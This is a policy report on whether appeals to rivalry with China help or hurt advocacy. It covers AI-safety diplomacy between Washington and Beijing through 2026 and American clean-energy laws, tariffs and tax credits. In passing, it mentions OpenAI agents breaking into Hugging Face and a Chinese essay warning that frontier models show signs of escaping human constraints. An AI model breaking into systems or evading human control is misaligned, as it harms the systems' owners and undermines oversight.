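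A randomised experiment can separate these motives better. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults, split into four groups. One group read a nationalist message about staying ahead in AI, another read about the dangers of an arms race, a third read an appeal to common humanity, and the fourth read none of these. Everyone then rated how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, and that it should work hard with China to avoid an arms race.

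The nationalist message made little difference to either answer. The warning about an arms race reduced support for more military investment by about a quarter, but it didn't significantly increase support for cooperation. Many people supported both, so they saw no contradiction between competing with China and making agreements with it.

This gives advocates no reason to think they must talk about China to win public support for safety laws. But Zhang and Dafoe ran their experiment in 2018, before most people had used a chatbot, and asked about military spending instead of a safety bill. Their subjects were also members of the public, while safety advocates who appealed to rivalry with China were mostly trying to persuade a few hundred officials in Washington, who may respond differently.

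## Talks between the United States and China on AI risk

Officials in Beijing also hear what Americans tell officials in Washington about beating China. Critics of competition framing feared this most, because it might make it harder for the two governments to agree on limits on AI that could endanger both countries. The harm the argument could do depends partly on what China is trying to achieve.

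### Is China racing to AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped write the 2018 warning about race rhetoric, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that China is not trying to reach superintelligence first and turn it into permanent power over everyone else. He accepted that the two countries compete in AI, but pointed out that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote his conclusion that the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States. Rendall and colleagues quote a stronger line, that the story of a contest for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

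China's published plans mostly support him, since the AI+ initiative leaves out AGI and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 treats it cautiously. Transformer adds that the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who promises to develop it may mean something less ambitious than an American reader would assume. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Some prominent scientists, including Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of computing's Turing Award, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world, which is a reason to spend money on robots instead of ever larger data centres.

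The heads of Chinese AI companies, however, talk openly of building AGI. Transformer plays down their ambitions by noting that Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But Zhipu is a small company, and Alibaba promised in 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. Low spending is also weak evidence of low ambition, because China can't buy the best chips.

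Amadori and colleagues, some of whom work for a group that campaigns against superintelligence, see signs of growing interest from Beijing. The state-controlled Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan for AI and robotics, and the authorities reportedly warned leading figures in Chinese AI not to travel to the United States. The money fits a plan to automate factories at least as well as a race to AGI, but the travel warning suggests that Beijing thinks these people know things worth protecting. Still, Rendall and colleagues find nothing yet like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and Chinese companies still publish many of their best models for anyone to download.

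Chinese official statements about AI's dangers have changed more than official goals. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, compares the 2024 and 2025 versions of China's AI safety framework and finds more about misuse and loss of control in the 2025 version. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a large state-affiliated Chinese think tank has accepted that AGI might escape human control, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon.

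In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a much more alarmed essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is not policy, but it is strong evidence that some people near the top of the Chinese system have thought about superintelligence.

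### Why it matters whether the premise is true

If China isn't racing, American talk of a race could persuade it to start, as Werner warned. Its leaders might then gather the country's computing power into one project and stop publishing models, and Americans would cite this as proof that they had been right. Rendall and colleagues share this worry. Safety advocates who had repeated the claim that China was racing would be partly to blame for a race they had wanted to avoid.

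If China is already racing, this danger mostly disappears, because it would carry on whatever safety advocates said. The advocates would then need a plan for dealing with a determined rival. Talks could still be worthwhile. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to set up a hotline and limit nuclear tests, even though both kept building missiles.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also saw a danger in the two governments disagreeing about what AI could do. He asked whether mutual assured destruction would have worked if leaders had disagreed wildly about what nuclear weapons could do. A government that regards superintelligence as a fantasy won't race to build it, but it has little reason to sign a treaty against it either. Persuading Beijing that superintelligence is possible may therefore make both an agreement and a race more likely. The Qiushi essay could contribute to either.

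### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

The two governments have discussed AI risk several times since 2023. They have put very little in writing.

| Meeting | In writing | Only spoken, or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A declaration that both governments signed, warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Any duty to act on the warning |
| Geneva, May 2024 | No joint statement | Both sides expressed satisfaction |
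| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, in both governments' accounts | Any way to check compliance |
| Beijing, May 2026 | China's announcement of a government dialogue on AI | The subjects and the starting date |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, in both governments' accounts | What counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China's statement that AI must stay under human control | "Joint guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions |

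The Bletchley declaration came out of a British summit, and more than two dozen other governments signed it. Two weeks later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed that their officials would discuss AI directly, which they did in Geneva on May 14, 2024. *Keeping the genie bottled* (Sun and Zhang, 2024), a commentary for the state newspaper China Daily, called the exchange "in-depth, professional and constructive".

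American accounts are more critical. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China for Biden's National Security Council, recalls in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Washington sent technical experts to explain the gravest shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, gives a similar account but attributes the failure to the two delegations expecting different conversations. If they are right, chip controls hindered the first official talks on AI safety, though the Chinese diplomats were complaining about the controls themselves rather than the argument for them.

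Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the two countries' most specific joint statement about AI. It required little concession from either side, since neither leader is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. McGuire doubts that both countries would give up any other military use of AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, one of the two China Daily commentators, wants to extend the agreement to other nuclear powers and add detailed methods for assessing risk. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

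Official talks on AI risk then stopped until May 2026, but unofficial ones continued. Brookings (2026) says its long-running dialogue with Tsinghua survived because of "mutual interest, not mutual trust". The National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026) reports that both delegations at another unofficial meeting, in October 2025, recognised that AI poses risks no country can deal with alone. In spring 2026 three American researchers went to China to talk about loss of control. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes this as making "the American case" on one of the most consequential risks of the time, although the risk has nothing to do with nationality.

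Donald Trump visited Beijing that May. China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would start a dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, called planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements, and said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state groups such as terrorists. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue* notes that the official Chinese announcement gave no details of what the dialogue would cover. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody had signed anything by September.

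Xi's visit to Washington that month produced an agreement on AI, which the two sides published in slightly different wording. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists it seventh of eight. The two countries would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", meet again in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House published nearly the same sentence with "SI" instead of "AI" and said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, but Xinhua continued to call it AI.

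An incident channel could be useful even if the dialogue achieves nothing. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has warned that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese bank instead, US officials would have needed to explain quickly that nobody had ordered it. But the White House did not define what counts as an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, also quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, as insisting that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

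Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, their third summit of the year. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China, in its account, spoke of keeping AI "always under human control". At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in the city the same day, Trump opposed global rules on AI and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

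The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go much further than the nuclear pledge. But Voice of America reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work. The word "involved" could arguably cover an officer who only glances at a list of targets before a machine attacks them.

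### Evidence that race talk did harm

In July 2025 Samm Sacks, a researcher at the Washington think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one of the meetings there pointed to the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", and said it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Critics of competition framing had predicted this harm, and the participant was in a position to see it.

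The remark comes from one unnamed person, and the American who passed it on was already critical of race talk. That September the Chinese authorities published the version of their safety framework that gave more attention to loss of control, so the people arguing for guardrails had evidently not lost. Trump's officials, not safety advocates, produced the plan.

In spring 2026 Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on regulating AI. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded policy group American Edge Project, said lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign against American data centres. Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

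Attacks like these may well discourage politicians with less secure seats than Sanders, who went on to propose a ban on superintelligence. But they did not prevent official talks. Within weeks of writing that post, Bessent was in Beijing presenting an AI dialogue as a triumph. An administration that has promised to beat China can probably negotiate with China more easily than its critics can, because few people will accuse it of being soft. If so, talk of a race politically hurts mostly people outside the government who ask for cooperation, including many safety advocates.

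Chinese specialists criticize American talk of a race but have not rejected cooperation. In comments that AI Safety in China collected around the May summit, Xiao said the race narrative amplifies mistrust and rewards the wrong things, then recommended narrow talks on subjects such as testing methods. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said that the harder each side seeks safety in a technological lead, the less secure it may become. She added that China would not accept safety rules that the United States had written alone. That is a problem for plans like Aschenbrenner's, in which the United States wins and then offers China terms.

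Beijing is partly responsible for how little the talks have achieved. According to a commentary from CISS, Tsinghua University's centre for security studies, Beijing has not set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue, which leaves Washington to propose many of the topics.

Race talk has therefore not stopped the governments from meeting, but its effect on what they could have agreed to is much harder to judge. They have agreed to so little that a better relationship could easily have produced more. However, Taiwan, trade and chip controls would have divided them even if no safety advocate had mentioned a race.

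### Did pressure bring Beijing to the table?

Some supporters of chip controls think the controls help diplomacy. McGuire, writing before the May summit, argued that China worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists with dangerous models, and therefore sees any limit on AI as a way to keep it in second place. He considered three ways to change that view. Washington could let China catch up and hope for good faith, which he thought reckless. It could wait for a disaster to frighten Chinese leaders. Or it could tighten the controls until the American lead grew from eight months to 18 or 24. He reasoned that the longer lead would make Chinese leaders see American AI as a serious threat and accept limits on their own developers in return for even modest limits on American ones.

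McGuire cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in support. Nine months after it, Washington and Moscow signed the hotline agreement and the test ban treaty, although their earlier talks had failed. But that history fits his second option better than his third. America already had many times more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in 1962, and this had not produced a treaty. Shared fear seems to have done more to bring about an agreement, and the Soviet Union spent the following years building enough missiles to catch up. McGuire also leaves out the effect of pressure on hostility, which can cancel the benefit of a larger lead in this report's earlier calculation.

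McGuire concedes that Beijing "has long sought such a dialogue", so its participation in talks is not evidence that pressure works. A change in what Beijing will accept would be better evidence. McGuire's view would look much stronger if Chinese officials offered limits on their own labs after Washington tightened controls, or stopped asking for chips in return for talking about safety.

So far, the dates don't favour the idea that pressure on China improves talks. The Biden administration tightened controls in October 2023 and Xi agreed to talks the next month. That fits, but his diplomats still wanted to discuss chips at the talks in Geneva. After the controls tightened again in December 2024, there were no official talks on AI risk for well over a year. They resumed the same month the Commerce Department licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The United States then restricted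 chip exports further just before the Shenzhen summit, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Xi still called for coordination on safety. That suggests that pressure needn't end talks.

Shared alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model explains the timing better. The model's hacking abilities became public the month before the May summit and seem to have "spooked officials into opening a dialogue", according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, which is referring to American officials. Researchers at a leading Chinese foreign policy institute also cited Mythos that May as an example of how fast the risks were growing. McGuire could reply that an American model frightened Beijing because America was ahead, but Mythos was not a chip control, and it alarmed Washington too.

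Singer agrees with McGuire that the United States should not trade chips for promises about safety, but he sees grounds for talks that don't depend on pressure. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark of Anthropic said the results were similar to his company's. Singer suggests that the two governments start by comparing how they test models, without revealing the prompts that extract sensitive information or specialist knowledge of biology. Neither government would have to slow down or trust the other much to do this.

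## Clean energy: energy independence and the race with China

Climate advocates appealed to foreign threats well before AI safety advocates did, so more is known about the results. In the 2000s they promoted clean energy as a way to stop buying oil from unfriendly governments. From about 2010 they promoted it as an industry that China would dominate if the United States didn't hurry.

### Freedom from foreign oil

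By 2005 the United States was importing about 60 percent of its oil, and many Americans connected that oil with the September 11 attacks and the war in Iraq. In 2003 the columnist Arianna Huffington helped launch television advertisements suggesting that people who drove large cars were funding terrorists. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a leading environmental group, worked in a coalition called Set America Free with hawks such as James Woolsey, a former CIA director. Both wanted cars to burn less petrol, but for different reasons. President Bush had refused to limit carbon dioxide emissions, but in 2006 he told Congress that America was "addicted to oil".

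In December 2007 Bush signed the Energy Independence and Security Act. Its main provisions covered cars, renewable fuel, and the efficiency of appliances and lighting (Congressional Research Service, *Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007*, 2007).

| Measure | What the 2007 law required | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy | An average of 35 miles per gallon by model year 2020 | Later presidents raised and lowered the target. Congress ended the fines in 2025 |
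| Light bulbs | Bulbs using at least a quarter less power from 2012, and a stricter standard by 2020 | Congress blocked enforcement of the first stage. Trump stopped the second in 2019 and Biden restored it in 2022 |
| Renewable fuel | 9 billion gallons in 2008, rising to 36 billion in 2022 | About 21 billion gallons in 2022, mostly corn ethanol. The mandate continues |

The House had also voted to require utilities to get 15 percent of their electricity from renewable sources by 2020, but the Senate dropped the requirement. American power stations burned hardly any oil, so senators had no reason to keep it for the sake of energy independence. Relying on the independence argument seems to have narrowed the legislation, although opposition from southern utilities might have been enough to defeat the requirement anyway.

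### How long the 2007 measures lasted

Fuel-economy standards were older than the campaign. Congress created them in 1975, after an Arab oil embargo, and tightened them in 2007. A carmaker that missed its target paid a fine for each tenth of a mile per gallon, multiplied by the number of cars it had sold. At the rate for 2022 models, about $15 a tenth, a company that sold a million cars averaging two miles per gallon below its target would owe $300 million. Some carmakers preferred to pay, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* points out. Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, paid $190.7 million in 2024, according to Reuters' *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties* (2025).

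In July 2025 Congress reduced the maximum fine for missing fuel economy standards to zero. Carmakers were still legally required to meet the standards but could no longer be fined for missing them, as Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties* explains. In September 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the standards, weakened them too. It expects new cars to average 34.9 miles per gallon by model year 2031, down from 50.4 under Biden's rules, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026). The 2007 law had required an average of 35 by 2020.

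Opponents of fuel economy standards cited the success of energy independence as an argument against them. In its *Comment on The Safer Affordable Fuel Efficient SAFE Vehicles Rule III* (2026), the Institute for Energy Research, a group that opposes most climate regulation, wrote that American oil production had more than doubled since 2008. Since the country now exported more petroleum than it imported, the group saw "zero need" to conserve oil. This mattered legally because the nation's need to conserve energy is one of four factors NHTSA must weigh when it sets a standard. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *NHTSA’s proposed fuel economy reset* lists the others as technical feasibility, economic practicability, and the effect of other vehicle rules. Climate is not on the list, though earlier administrations treated it as part of the need to conserve energy.

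An argument from climate damage would have held up better, because a gallon of petrol warms the planet equally whether the oil came from Texas or Saudi Arabia. Exporting oil also doesn't protect American drivers from high world prices. In *Trump Administration Guts Mile-Per-Gallon Auto Rule* (2026), the Center for Biological Diversity complained that the government was weakening fuel-economy standards just as drivers faced "sky-high prices at the pump".

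But the end of dependence was probably not the main reason for the rollback. In *President Trump & Transportation Secretary Duffy Finalize “Freedom Means Affordable Cars” Initiative*, the U.S. Department of Transportation promised to cut the average price of a new car by $1,300 and accused Biden's officials of illegally pushing electric cars. Trump's first administration had proposed weaker standards in 2018, when the country was still a net importer.

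Light bulbs had little to do with foreign oil. Republicans attacked the new standards as an intrusion on personal choice, and from 2011 Congress barred the Energy Department from spending money to enforce them. But manufacturers had already changed their production lines, and LED bulbs were becoming cheap. In federal household energy surveys, the share of homes using LEDs for most or all of their indoor lighting rose from 4 percent in 2015 to 47 percent in 2020. This change will probably outlast any argument over the rules, though much of it was due to falling prices.

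The ethanol requirement has lasted best, but it may not have helped the climate. The *Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007* originally set a target of 36 billion gallons by 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Congress had expected most of the growth to come from fuels made from grass, wood and waste, but companies never learned to make enough of them cheaply. Corn farmers and distillers got a guaranteed market. In 2022 Tyler Lark and colleagues estimated in the journal PNAS that emissions from ethanol produced under the mandate were probably at least 24 percent higher than petrol's, once they counted the effect of ploughing up grassland to grow more corn. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory disputed the land-use estimates and put ethanol's emissions more than 40 percent below petrol's.

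Congress settled that dispute in the farmers' favour in its 2025 tax law, at least for a related subsidy. It extended the tax credit for clean fuels by two years, to the end of 2029, and forbade officials to count indirect land-use change, which happens when growing crops for fuel leads farmers elsewhere to clear land for food. As Pierson's work on policy feedback would lead one to expect, the ethanol industry depended on the policy and had votes in farm states. That made the policy durable, whether or not it helped the climate.

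### Independence as an argument for drilling

Energy independence was always an argument for fossil fuels as well as clean energy. Richard Nixon called for it in 1973, and his plan relied heavily on coal, nuclear power and Alaskan oil. "Drill, baby, drill" became a Republican slogan in 2008, within a year of the Energy Independence and Security Act. Supporters of the Keystone XL pipeline promoted it as a way to buy oil from friendly Canada instead of Venezuela.

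Hydraulic fracturing did far more than efficient cars to end American dependence on imported oil. Drillers used it to release oil from shale, and in 2020 the country exported more petroleum than it imported. In March 2017 Trump signed an order called "Promoting Energy Independence and Economic Growth", which began the repeal of Obama's limits on carbon dioxide from power stations.

Environmental groups had helped persuade the public that the problem with oil was where it came from. Anyone who believed that had no reason to object to American oil. Presidents of both parties had promoted the idea for thirty years, so the groups probably added little to it, but by repeating it they gave up the chance to argue that oil shouldn't be judged by its origin. Safety advocates had a similar problem when David Sacks began to defend chip sales as a way to win the race with China.

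### A Sputnik moment without a space programme

The contest with China began in earnest on November 29, 2010, when Steven Chu, Obama's energy secretary and a Nobel-winning physicist, spoke at the National Press Club in Washington. *Is the Energy Race our new “Sputnik” Moment?* (Chu, 2010) starts with the Soviet satellite of 1957 and President Eisenhower's appeal for more scientists. The American Physical Society's *U.S. New ‘Sputnik Moment’* (2010) lists some of Chu's evidence: China was installing wind power faster than any other country and made 40 percent of the world's solar panels.

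Chu needed a new argument because the Senate had given up that summer on a national limit on greenhouse gases, and the Republicans had won the House four weeks before his speech. Obama repeated the Sputnik comparison in his State of the Union address in January 2011 and asked for 80 percent of electricity to come from clean sources by 2035. Congress did not pass the clean electricity target. Within a year of the Sputnik launch, Congress had created NASA and a large programme of aid for science education.

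In August 2011, Solyndra, a Californian solar company with a $535 million federal loan guarantee, went bankrupt, partly because Chinese panels had become so cheap. The failure embarrassed advocates of the race argument. Republicans took it as proof that the government should not pick companies, while solar manufacturers responded by asking for tariffs.

### What the tariffs did

The first request for duties came from SolarWorld, a German company with a factory in Oregon. Many American installers opposed it, because cheap panels were good for their business. The Obama administration imposed duties on Chinese solar cells in 2012 and closed a loophole for Taiwanese ones soon afterwards. In 2018 Trump put a 30 percent tariff on nearly all imported panels that would fall by five percentage points a year. Biden extended a version of it, and in 2024 he raised a separate tariff on Chinese solar cells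 to 50 percent.

China retaliated against the early duties by imposing its own duties on American polysilicon, the raw material for most solar panels. One American producer, Hemlock Semiconductor, abandoned a nearly finished plant in Tennessee that had cost $1.2 billion.

Estimates of the damage to solar deployment vary with who made them. In 2019 the Solar Energy Industries Association, which opposed Trump's tariff, projected that it would prevent the installation of 10.5 gigawatts of solar power by 2021, about as much as the country had installed in 2018. John Helveston, Gang He and Michael Davidson published a more independent estimate in Nature in 2022, but it covered the value of global trade in panels rather than the effect of any particular tariff. They found that global supply chains had saved American installers about $24 billion between 2008 and 2020. They projected that if countries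 switched to making their own panels, prices in 2030 would be 20 to 25 percent higher than with open trade.

Panels account for perhaps a third of the cost of a solar farm, so an increase of that size would raise the cost of the whole project by about 7 or 8 percent. That is enough to stop some projects, but the United States still installed about 50 gigawatts of new solar in 2024, up from about 3 in 2012. By then American buyers were paying two or three times the world price for panels, partly because of the tariffs and partly because of a ban on goods made with forced labour in Xinjiang.

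The effect of tariffs on electric car prices is harder to measure. In 2024 Biden raised the tariff on Chinese electric cars from 25 to 100 percent, but almost none were on sale in the United States, so nobody could compare prices before and after. BYD was selling a small electric car in China for about $10,000, while the average new electric car in America cost more than $50,000. Tariffs explain only part of that gap, since Americans buy bigger cars and Chinese makers have lower costs and more state support. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) accepted that both governments had good reasons to support their industries but warned that an expanding trade war could slow the move to clean energy.

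### The bargain of 2022

The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 was the largest climate law in American history, and its backers promoted it partly as a way to catch up with China. It passed the Senate by one vote. Joe Manchin, the West Virginia Democrat who had held up earlier versions, had said he did not want Americans to wait in line for batteries from China. The tax credit for new electric cars reflected that worry.

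A buyer could claim up to $7,500, in two halves. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law*, the first half required a rising share of the battery's critical minerals to come from the United States, a trade partner or North American recycling. The second required a rising share of the battery's parts to come from North America. A car lost the whole credit if its battery contained relevant minerals or parts from a "foreign entity of concern", which included any company under Chinese jurisdiction.

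The sourcing rules made fewer cars eligible for the buyers' tax credit, but this set climate policy back less than the text of the law would suggest. A separate credit for business vehicles had no sourcing rules, and dealers could claim it for cars they leased to ordinary customers. Someone who wanted a car with a Chinese battery could lease one and still save $7,500.

Manchin's vote makes clean energy one of the better cases for arguing from rivalry with China. The Inflation Reduction Act would not have passed without him, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress's “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments* reports that investment in low-carbon technology was 71 percent higher in the two years after the act than the two years before. But he also won lower deficits and new leases for oil and gas drilling, so the battery rules may not have decided his vote.

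### What Congress cut and what it kept

Republicans took control of Congress and the presidency in January 2025, and on July 4 Trump signed a tax law that rewrote the climate credits. If rivalry with China had protected the credits, those with limits on Chinese suppliers should have fared better than the rest.

| Subsidy | Limits on Chinese companies in 2022 | What the 2025 law did to the subsidy | Limits afterwards |
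|---|---|---|---|
| New electric cars | Yes | Ended on September 30, 2025 | Ended with the credit |
| Used, leased and business electric cars | No | Ended on September 30, 2025 | None |
| Vehicle chargers | No | Ended on June 30, 2026 | None |
| Home solar and energy-saving improvements | No | Ended on December 31, 2025 | None |
| Wind and solar farms | No | Must start construction by July 4, 2026, or operate by the end of 2027 | Added |
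| New nuclear, geothermal and energy storage | No | Full credit if construction starts by the end of 2033 | Added |
| Making clean-energy parts | No | Wind parts end after 2027 and most minerals phase out from 2031. Solar and battery parts keep their schedule | Added |
| Existing nuclear plants | No | Kept until the end of 2032 | Added |
| Carbon capture | No | Kept, with higher payments for carbon that companies reuse | Added |
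| Clean fuels | No | Extended from 2027 to 2029 | Added |
| Hydrogen | No | Construction must start before 2028 instead of 2033 | None |

Before 2025, only the tax credit for new electric cars barred Chinese companies in this way. Congress abolished that credit and put similar limits on six others, which Bracewell's *What Are the FEOC Rules* (2026) lists. The 2022 bargain's restrictions on China therefore spread to other subsidies even though the one they were first attached to ended.

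The new rules go well beyond batteries. A company loses all six credits if the Chinese government or a Chinese company controls it, if one such owner holds 25 percent of it, or if Chinese lenders hold 15 percent of its debt. It also loses three of the credits if it pays a Chinese company under a contract, including some technology licences, that gives the Chinese company effective control of a plant. To qualify for those three, projects and parts must also pass a test of Chinese content. A project's score is the percentage of the total cost of its manufactured products that comes from companies that are not prohibited. A solar farm that starts construction in 2026 needs a score of at least 40 percent, so if its equipment cost $100 million, no more than $60 million of it could come from prohibited companies. The limit tightens in later years.

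Limits on China did not visibly protect the tax credit for new electric cars. That credit had strict sourcing rules, but it ended on the same day as the business credit, which had none. According to the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025), repealing the three electric-car credits will save the government about $190 billion by 2034. Party and technology better explain which credits Congress repealed. Republicans tended to like nuclear power, carbon capture and crop-based fuels, and Trump especially disliked wind turbines.

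Three days after signing the law, Trump issued an order aimed at ending subsidies for wind and solar power. Its title, quoted in A&O Shearman's *Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, called them "Unreliable, Foreign Controlled Energy Sources". Fifteen years after Chu cited China's strength in solar panels as a reason for Americans to build more of them, it had become a reason to stop subsidizing people who installed them.

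None of this proves that climate advocates brought the reversal on themselves. Trump called climate change a Chinese hoax in 2012, and he would have attacked wind subsidies in other terms if nobody had mentioned a clean-energy race. The China rules also gave legislators a respectable way to cut spending, since the Treasury saves money on every project that fails the test.

### Did factories protect the subsidies?

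Defenders of the 2022 bargain reply, with good reason, that tariffs and sourcing rules build political support that cheap imports can't. A country that imports all its solar panels still has installers and satisfied customers, but making panels at home adds factory workers and members of Congress who want to protect the factories. On this view, higher prices are worth paying for a policy that will last.

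There is some evidence for this. American factories could make about 8 gigawatts of solar panels a year in 2022 and more than 50 by early 2025. Most of the new clean-energy investment went to districts that Republicans represented, and in August 2024 eighteen House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal the credits wholesale. The eventual law cut the credit for making parts less than the credits for buying cars. Projections in the Congressional Research Service account suggest that the cost of the parts credit will fall by about half, and makers of solar and battery parts kept their original schedule to 2032. Nearly half a million households had claimed the credit for a new electric car in 2023, but once they had the money, they had little reason to defend the credit for future buyers.

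The factories did little to protect the credits, though. Nearly all the Republicans who had asked to save the credits voted for the final law. Three years was perhaps too short a test, because many of the factories had not opened. Corn ethanol, a much older industry, ended 2025 with more support than it had before. If ethanol is typical, domestic industry does build lasting support, but for whatever that industry makes.

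### Experiments on how to argue for climate policy

We can't tell from the laws whether voters needed to hear about rivals. In December 2010 Teresa Myers and three colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of 1,127 Americans to read a news article about climate change. Each person read one of three versions, which stressed the dangers to the environment, public health or national security, along with the benefits of acting. The researchers had already sorted people by how worried they were, from alarmed to dismissive.

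Across these groups, the health version was the most likely to make people hopeful. The security version seemed to anger people who doubted climate change, the very people such arguments are meant to persuade. Myers and her colleagues, who published the study in 2012, described this only as a possible boomerang effect. They also measured emotions rather than support for any law, and people angered by the argument might still support clean energy projects.

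In 2016, Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath measured support for climate policy in two experiments with 1,675 participants in all. They justified the policy by the risks of climate change, by new technology and jobs, by better health or by stronger communities. Changing the justification made no reliable difference to support, and they suggested that advocates might as well keep talking about climate risk. Neither experiment mentioned a foreign rival, so the result is only a reason for caution about reframing in general.

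*Green Protectionism in the Eyes of the Beholder*, a draft paper by the political scientist Park (2024), comes closer to the China argument. Park described to people an electric-car subsidy modelled on the one in the Inflation Reduction Act. Some read that only American-made cars would qualify. Others also read that the restriction would create jobs, or that it would protect national security, and some read how each party had voted.

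Neither reason raised overall support, although the security argument did convince people that the policy would make the country safer. Support fell among Democrats and among people who cared most about the environment. They may have disliked the restriction itself more than the arguments for it, since limiting a subsidy to American cars makes it worse for the climate. Either way, the draft suggests that the bargain can lose natural supporters without gaining others.

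Opinion polls are more encouraging. Third Way, a centrist Democratic think tank, surveyed 800 likely voters for *How to Talk About Clean Energy and China in 2024* and found them more supportive of investing in clean energy when told it would make America more competitive with China. In a later poll, Third Way's *Top Takeaways on US-China Polling*, enthusiasm for competing in clean industries rose by six points after people learned how much China was investing. The same respondents opposed tariffs on China by 56 percent to 38. Asia Society's *Understanding American Voter Attitudes Toward U.S.-China Climate Cooperation* found that competition with China raised support for clean energy across party lines, but also that most voters ranked climate second only to nuclear disarmament as a subject for cooperation with China. Many people evidently want to both compete and cooperate with China on clean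 energy, as they do on AI.

Third Way was looking for messages to help Democrats answer Republican attacks, and its poll gave only one side's argument, which is an easy test. Six points is also a modest gain for an argument that opponents can use for their own side. Manchin remains the best evidence that arguing from rivalry works, but he was a single senator with a deciding vote and his own views on batteries.

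### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A solar farm in China slightly reduces warming for the whole world, so a race between China and the United States to install the most panels would be a very good one. China added about 277 gigawatts of solar power in 2024, more than five times what the United States did, and its factories helped make panels so cheap that poorer countries now buy them without subsidies. If the United States loses the clean-energy race, it loses jobs in places like Ohio and some security of supply, but American climate advocates still get much of what they wanted.

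Safety advocates have no such consolation in a race to build powerful AI. If they are right about the danger, a rival that moves faster may take more risks, and an accident in its laboratories could harm everyone. The rival's speed also pressures the leader to take fewer precautions, as in the calculation by Armstrong and colleagues.

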